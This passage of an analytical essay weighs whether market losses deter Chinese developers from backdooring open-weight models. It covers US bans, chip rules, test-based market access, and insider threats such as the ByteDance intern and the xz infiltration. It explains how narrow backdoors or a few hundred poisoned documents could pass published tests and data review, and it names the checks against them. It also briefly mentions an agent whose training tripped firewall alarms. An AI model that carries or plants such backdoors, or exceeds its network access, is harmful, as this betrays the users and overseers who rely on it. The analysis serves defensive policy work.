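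The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* summarizes an Axios report that Trump administration officials had discussed sanctions, security warnings, and an executive order making American companies liable for the Chinese models they host. The Commerce Department had drafted rules by the summer of 2025, but advisers who favored lighter regulation blocked them. Supporters of restrictions regained influence after Moonshot released Kimi K3. A source told Axios that the actual policy was "slower and more durable" than a ban and relied on purchasing rules, threats of sanctions, and public pressure.

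Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had similarly predicted that officials would create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off", but not so much that the biggest cloud companies stopped hosting Chinese models. A bank might then drop Kimi because its lawyers feared a future rule, even though no one had forbidden it to use the model.

Regulatory doubt of this kind may weaken the deterrent more than a formal ban covering the same customers. A ban has written grounds that a developer can at least try to answer. But nothing Moonshot does to its weights will reassure a bank's lawyers if they are worried about what a regulator might think next year.

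In November the Commerce Department announced another measure that applies whether or not a model has a backdoor. American suppliers will need permission to sell advanced chips to data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at the computing power of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule also requires licenses for chip exports to five countries, including Singapore, where Moonshot is hiring.

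The chip rule doesn't stop anyone from using a Chinese model, but it could limit how much access Moonshot sells through its own service, which has already had to turn away subscribers for lack of computers. Pak (2026) reports in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* that some analysts expect more restrictions. A developer that also expects them will already count some of its future foreign income as lost.

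### Customers who already refuse

Private companies also exclude Chinese models without any government telling them to. Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, quotes AI researcher Nathan Lambert's claim that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models come from China. Lambert included companies that would run the models on their own machines and whose engineers understand that the weights can't send anything back to the developer.

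Willison says companies can't rule out backdoors in the code a model writes because the training data is closed. Companies that refuse Chinese models already treat Qwen roughly as they would if someone had found a backdoor in it, so Alibaba can't lose their business by planting one.

Lambert's team makes a competing open model, OLMo, and he saw the distrust as an opportunity for it. In the quoted passage, from May 2025, he doesn't estimate how many companies refuse Chinese models. Airbnb and Uber have since become known users of Qwen, so some large American companies evidently overcame the objection or never had it.

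The customers who remain may also react differently to a scandal. The most cautious buyers have already stayed away, so those still using Kimi or Qwen may care more about price and be more forgiving. But a company that defended its choice of a Chinese model to worried directors might feel especially betrayed. If the first effect is stronger, buyers who refuse in advance reduce $L$ by more than the value of their own business, because the remaining customers would also react less strongly.

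### How much is left to lose

The \$20 billion cut in the example is probably much larger than any loss existing bans have caused. The DHS order leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek, and federal agencies were unlikely to be a large source of income for a company that gives its weights away and sells API access at a steep discount. If bans had cost a developer only \$1 billion of its original \$50 billion stake, the expected loss from the broad payload would fall from \$15.4 billion to \$15.1 billion.

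DeepSeek is also the only developer the DHS order names, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. Moonshot still has American cloud partners, a planned stock listing and rapidly growing sales. No American measure has taken these away, and they are most of what Moonshot would lose if someone found a backdoor in Kimi.

Moonshot also benefits from American companies that want access to open models. In July 2026, 179 signatories, led by the startup accelerator Y Combinator, urged the administration not to cut startups off from models available abroad. The Atlantic Council reports that they cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined the appeal, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The survey covers open models from every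 country, so it can't show how much of this demand is for Chinese models.

The possibility of a wider ban can also strengthen the deterrent. Governments did more lasting damage to Huawei and Kaspersky than customers did, so a Chinese developer has good reason to fear that a proven backdoor would give Washington grounds for a ban. Suppose a developer sees a 90 percent chance that Washington will close a \$20 billion market if it catches the developer, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. Being caught would then add \$16 billion to the developer's expected loss. If the developer comes to think a ban is 60 percent likely even if it behaves, that amount falls to \$6 billion.

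The threat therefore deters most while evidence could still change the decision. In the summer of 2026, large American companies were arguing publicly against restrictions, and a working trigger for a backdoor in Kimi K3 would probably have ended that argument within days. Once a ban looks inevitable, the developer has few future sales in that market to protect, which puts it close to the final period in Klein and Leffler's model.

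Presumed guilt also raises $a$, because people who already distrust a developer will need less proof before they blame it. This partly offsets the smaller $L$. If the chance of firm blame for the broad payload rose from 60 to 90 percent, the expected loss with $L$ at \$30 billion would be \$13.6 billion, recovering most of the drop from \$15.4 billion. But distrustful people will also blame an honest developer more quickly when a training artifact makes its model behave strangely.

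### What a ban does to the value of a backdoor

A ban can also make a backdoor less useful, because it keeps the model away from some of the targets an intelligence service would most like to reach. For example, a payload meant for the State Department would be of little use if the department couldn't install the model.

The \$90 million value of the operation against one company was based on a 30 percent chance that the target would adopt the model. If a ban halves that chance to 15 percent, the value falls to \$45 million, which is below the reduced expected loss of \$76 million, so the developer should again leave the backdoor out. On these figures, a ban restores the deterrent it weakened only if it pushes the chance of adoption below about 25 percent.

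Bans protect government targets well but private ones poorly. The DHS order takes away the chance to spy on the Justice Department through DeepSeek, but a German chemical company or an American drug laboratory can still adopt the model. If bans reduce what the developer stands to lose without protecting those companies, the companies become slightly more attractive targets.

Bans don't put targets completely out of reach. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* warns that code written for a startup may later end up with a defense contractor. An agency that never runs a Chinese model could still buy software written by one, and the vendor might not know which model its coding tool used. The ban on third-party products is meant to close this gap, but contractors can report only what they can trace.

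A ban may also lower the chance of discovering a backdoor. Agencies that remove a model stop watching what it does on their networks, and contractors that remove it have no business reason to study it. The drop may be small, because American intelligence agencies can still download and inspect the weights, but a backdoor aimed at a particular workplace is easiest to notice where people use the model.

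### Access that depends on a test

Governments could restore some of the incentive by letting a developer into a market if its model passes a test. Two essays in Just Security propose versions of this. *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recommends requiring every capable model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control, and withdrawing any model that later testing finds unsafe. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that the US government test Chinese models, publish the results, set standards, and then restrict the models that present too much risk.

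A test rewards good conduct only if it rejects backdoored models more often than clean ones. The earlier formula applies here too, with $q_c$ now the chance that the test shuts out a backdoored model and $q_0$ the chance that it shuts out a clean one. With access worth \$20 billion and invented probabilities, the results are:

| Policy | Clean model shut out | Backdoored model shut out | Value of keeping the model clean |
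|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional ban | 100% | 100% | \$0 |
| No entry rule | 0% | 0% | \$0 |
| Test, broad payload | 10% | 80% | \$14 billion |
| Test, narrow payload | 10% | 11% | \$200 million |
| Stricter test that nearly all Chinese models fail, broad payload | 95% | 99% | \$800 million |

The last column counts only the effect of the entry rule, so a developer in an open market would still fear a scandal. But market access gives a developer no more reason to avoid backdoors under an unconditional ban than under no rule at all.

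The stricter test in the last row is close to what *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes. The essay lists backdoors among the things a standard should measure, along with jailbreaks, hijacking of agents, and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. It adds that no existing Chinese model would come close to passing. Chinese law requires developers to train their models to give politically acceptable answers, so a model with no backdoor would probably still fail on ideology. A developer that expects to fail anyway gains very little from keeping its model free of backdoors.

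There may be good reasons to keep a model that repeats Beijing's account of Tiananmen Square out of American schools. But a separate pass mark for backdoors would preserve the incentive not to insert them, because a Chinese model rejected for schools over its politics could still qualify for use in a factory.

The essay also considers legal powers that don't depend on test results. The Commerce Department used one against Kaspersky, and used it again in January 2025 to prohibit connected-vehicle technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. If Washington banned Moonshot on the same grounds, having clean weights would not protect the company. The essay recommends basing restrictions on test results instead, which would be fairer to developers and, it argues, more likely to survive a legal challenge.

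*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* has the opposite weakness. Its three risk areas don't explicitly include hidden behavior, so clean and backdoored models might pass equally often. Its provision for withdrawing a model later is more useful as a deterrent, because a developer could lose the access it gained in 2026 if a scanner invented in 2029 found a backdoor.

Testers don't need Beijing's permission to examine open weights. American and British government institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3 within weeks of its release, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that governments could publish such results in days. The essay estimates that \$60 million a year would let CAISI, the American institute, do this work regularly. The cloud companies do little such testing. Microsoft states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include Chinese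 open-weight ones, and leaves the assessment to customers.

Money alone won't make the test good enough for narrow payloads. The \$200 million in the table is based on the assumption that the test catches about one in a hundred of the narrow backdoors that it would otherwise have let through. But a developer can run any published test on its own model first and submit only a backdoor that passes, which would eliminate the reward for honesty. Testers would have to keep some of their methods secret, change them often, and check that customers receive exactly the file that passed.

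An access rule would probably have to require evidence beyond the weights to reward a developer for leaving out a narrow backdoor. If Beijing permitted the arrangement described earlier, in which a developer leaves sealed training records with an independent auditor, governments could make access depend on it.

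## Insiders and infiltrated agents

A company's owners bear the loss when it is shut out of markets or fails entry tests. An intern, a contractor or a spy on the staff could plant a backdoor and bear almost none of that loss, so the developer's commercial stakes do little to deter them directly.

### What one person stands to lose

Write $G$ for what planting the backdoor is worth to the person, $q$ for the chance that someone identifies them, $F$ for what they would then lose, and $\sigma$ for the share of the company they own. Someone who cares only about average results goes ahead if

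$$G > q \times F + \sigma \times d\,[aL + (1-a)S]$$

The last term is the developer's expected loss multiplied by the person's share of the company. It is zero for an intern with no shares, whatever the company is worth. $G$ might be a bribe, revenge or service to a cause. For someone under threat, it is the harm they avoid by obeying. $F$ includes losing a career and perhaps spending years in prison.

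An employee with a grievance may want the company to suffer, and would then find a bigger scandal more appealing. But that employee has little use for secret access to a customer's network, and seems more likely to break something than to plant a narrow backdoor.

An agent of the home state is more worrying. China's intelligence law obliges citizens as well as companies to help with intelligence work, and an agency that recruits an engineer or gets its own officer hired doesn't have to deal with management's commercial objections. The agency may also be able to shield the agent from prosecution, which lowers $F$.

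An agent of another state might want people to find the backdoor. A government that hoped to drive customers away from Qwen could plant an incriminating backdoor and then arrange its discovery. That government would benefit from Alibaba's loss, so a larger $L$ would make the sabotage more attractive. There is no known example of this, but a guilty developer could use the possibility as an excuse.

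A contractor who writes training examples doesn't need access to the weights to plant a backdoor. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough, so one worker's output might suffice. The contractor may also supply several developers and have no particular reason to protect any of them.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known accusation that an insider sabotaged model training comes from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that an internal memo alleged an intern had altered code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. The changes significantly disrupted training for a research project.

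ByteDance dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, in August and told his university, but did not confirm the dismissal publicly until October. That month, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) put the damage at \$10 million in its headline. ByteDance said that online claims of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were grossly exaggerated and that the tampering had affected only one research project.

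Tian repeatedly denied involvement, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). ByteDance sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about \$1.1 million), its expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) describes such a large claim against an intern as unusual. No verdict seems to be public.

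Tian was a capable researcher. Yicai Global's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins global AI paper award* reports that an image-generation paper on which he was the first of five authors won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, days after news of the lawsuit.

If ByteDance's account is right, an intern had enough access to interfere with a training project over two months. But he disrupted the training, which gave his colleagues a reason to investigate. An insider who added one conditional behavior and left the model otherwise working normally would have given them much less to notice.

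### The infiltration of xz

The attack on xz, a free compression tool included in many versions of Linux, shows how patient an infiltrator can be. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement in October 2021 and kept sending more. In 2022 other accounts began complaining that Lasse Collin, who maintained xz as an unpaid hobby, was too slow. These accounts were probably fakes meant to make Collin hand over control, since their email addresses appeared nowhere else online. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

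In February 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public source code. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let the attacker run commands without logging in. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora by late March, when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, reported it after investigating unusually slow logins.

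Jia Tan, the pseudonymous maintainer who backdoored XZ Utils, had no salary, shares or reputation under a real name to lose. Akamai's *Critical Linux backdoor XZ Utils discovered* notes that state-sponsored groups are usually behind operations this long, but that nobody had attributed this one to a specific group.

A second person's review did not stop the attack. In 2023 Collin himself reworked a change that looked like an ordinary speed improvement but that the backdoor later relied on. Freund's discovery depended on the backdoor slowing the software down, which might not happen with a model. A model does the same amount of calculation per token whether or not its weights contain a backdoor.

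### Recruits at technology companies

Saudi officials recruited a Twitter employee for very little money. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*, Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships in the Middle East, met an official in London in December 2014 and received a watch he later priced at \$42,000. He then repeatedly looked up private information about accounts, including one belonging to an influential critic of the Saudi government. He later received two payments of \$100,000, the second after he had left Twitter.

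A colleague, Ali Alzabarah, allegedly accessed more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. One belonged to the dissident Omar Abdulaziz, according to Axios' *Former Twitter employees charged with spying on behalf of Saudi Arabia* (2019). Alzabarah left the country with his family soon after managers confronted him, as Firstpost's *Three charged in US with spying on Twitter users* reports.

A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit \$242,000. An appeals court later upheld the conviction but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had brought one charge, over a false invoice, in the wrong place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026).

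Twitter was worth more than \$20 billion when the bribes began, and Abouammo took about a hundred-thousandth of that amount. He sold information and did not change Twitter's product, but a bribe of that size might also tempt someone who could alter a model.

American AI laboratories have had their own insider cases. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

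Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers say the government has no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. The complaint does not allege spying. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that prosecutors left open whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. He was free on bond by November 25, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026).

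Alfozan's alleged messages suggest that equity in a company may not make an employee loyal to it. OpenAI paid him a base salary of \$385,000 plus equity, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and that he replied he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested and the shares were his to keep. An employee in that position needs the company to do well only until he can sell his shares.

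xAI made a similar allegation about timing in a 2025 lawsuit. It accuses an engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying confidential files on the day about \$7 million from selling his shares became available, according to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025). If that is true, he no longer had those shares to lose. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing AI secrets on behalf of China. None of these cases involved changing a model.

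The Twitter bribe gives a rough idea of how large a penalty would have to be. Suppose an engineer could earn \$242,000 by planting a narrow backdoor. If outsiders have a 1 percent chance of discovering it and then a 20 percent chance of identifying the engineer, $q$ is 0.2 percent, and $F$ would have to exceed \$121 million to deter an engineer who owns no shares. If the company's own checks also catch one attempt in ten, the required penalty falls to about \$2.4 million. Losing a career at Alfozan's salary and going to prison could easily be a loss that large, so even mediocre internal checks would deter this engineer far better than the risk of a public scandal.

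### Where one person could change a model

Many people handle a model between the collection of its training data and its release. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at different points in training and continue training from them.

| Stage | What one person could do | A check that might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Add documents from a source they control | Log the source of every document |
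| Buying examples | Supply examples that teach a hidden behavior | Have someone else redo a sample of the work |
| Training | Alter the code or the mix of data | Have a second engineer review every change |
| Storing checkpoints | Swap in an altered copy | Sign each checkpoint digitally |
| Release | Publish a file that testers never saw | Compare its checksum with the approved file's |

Reading samples of the data would rarely expose a small amount of poison. In the 250-document experiment, the poison made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. If that share of documents were poisoned, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1.6 percent chance of seeing one. A log of each document's source is more useful because an investigator who suspects one supplier can retrieve everything it provided.

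A digital signature shows who approved a checkpoint and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show that the training data was clean, and an insider who controls the signing key can sign a bad file. Signatures still matter more for models than for ordinary software because models are harder to rebuild independently. After the xz attack, Arch Linux began building xz from its public source code instead of relying on the packaged release, but nobody can cheaply retrain Kimi K3 to check that the published weights match the approved data and code.

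Engineers can also compare successive versions of a model. The developer has a copy from before each stage of training, which is a better reference than outside researchers had when they had to assume that some public model was clean. If a stage meant to improve mathematics also changed how the model edits network settings, engineers should investigate why. But ordinary training changes many behaviors at once, and the test prompts may never resemble a narrow trigger.

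### What is known about laboratories' controls

Most public evidence about American laboratories concerns who can see secrets, not who can change a model. In a Reuters investigation from November 2026, carried by The Indian Express as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, former employees and others said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many unrelated projects. Staff had also often modified internal tools, such as the sandboxes for testing models, without always checking the changes for security problems.

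OpenAI replied that it now reviews those tools regularly and that its main code store does not contain model weights. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people had to authorize access to its model weights, though its security standard at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

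Less is public about Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot don't seem to have said publicly who can alter their training data or checkpoints, and Colville notes that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests. Alibaba's team matched firewall alarms to the ROME agent's training records, so it evidently kept useful logs for that project. ByteDance eventually blamed a particular intern, which suggests that it had some record of who changed what, but its checks apparently didn't prevent the disruption.

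### When a company's stakes help indirectly

A defender of the deterrence claim could reply that a company with billions at risk will guard against its own staff. On this view, deterrence can work even if an intern doesn't care about the company's value, because the people who control his access do care.

The argument works well for broad backdoors. The estimated losses for the three Chinese developers put the expected cost of a broad backdoor at \$3.7 billion to \$12.4 billion, so controls that removed a 1 percent chance of an insider planting one would be worth \$37 million to \$124 million. For a narrow backdoor, the same reduction would be worth only \$380,000 to \$960,000, roughly one to two and a half times Alfozan's base salary. Review and signed checkpoints protect against both, so spending to prevent a broad backdoor also gives some protection against a narrow one.

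Competition discourages security measures that slow development. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by The Indian Express, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". An open-weight developer also has less reason than OpenAI to guard finished weights, because it plans to release them. Its controls may therefore focus on preventing theft of chips and training methods, which doesn't necessarily stop an authorized employee from changing a model.

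The indirect deterrent is weakest against the home state. A Chinese company might detect an engineer whom the Ministry of State Security had recruited, but it could hardly dismiss him safely if the ministry objected. It could act much more freely against a disgruntled intern or another country's spy.

### Why a company may keep quiet

A company that finds sabotage before release can discard the checkpoint, dismiss the culprit and tell nobody. After release the choice is harder, because copies are already in use. Suppose the company would lose \$2 billion by admitting the problem, but \$20 billion if it stayed silent and outsiders discovered both the backdoor and the cover-up. Silence is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. Almost all of the estimated range for narrow payloads is below that threshold, and none of the range for broad payloads is.

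That silence would harm customers, because releasing a clean version doesn't remove the old copies. In August 2025, more than a year after the xz backdoor's discovery was widely reported, researchers found it in a dozen Debian images on the software-sharing site Docker Hub, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*. Users who were never warned would have even less reason to delete a backdoored copy.

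OpenAI has disclosed one security incident and kept another quiet. It announced the hidden recorder on October 13, the day prosecutors unsealed their complaint, so the news would have come out anyway. It could also say that it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to the statement in Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail*. But OpenAI did not tell the public when an outsider broke into its internal messages in 2023, and The New York Times revealed the breach a year later.

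Routinely dismissing saboteurs quietly also reduces $F$, because the next insider can expect to lose a job but avoid prison and publicity. A company is more likely to disclose sabotage if it can prove that its leaders had no part in it. Unlike Juniper after the changes to its firewall code, a developer with signed checkpoints and logged changes might be able to name the person responsible, which would make admitting the sabotage less damaging.
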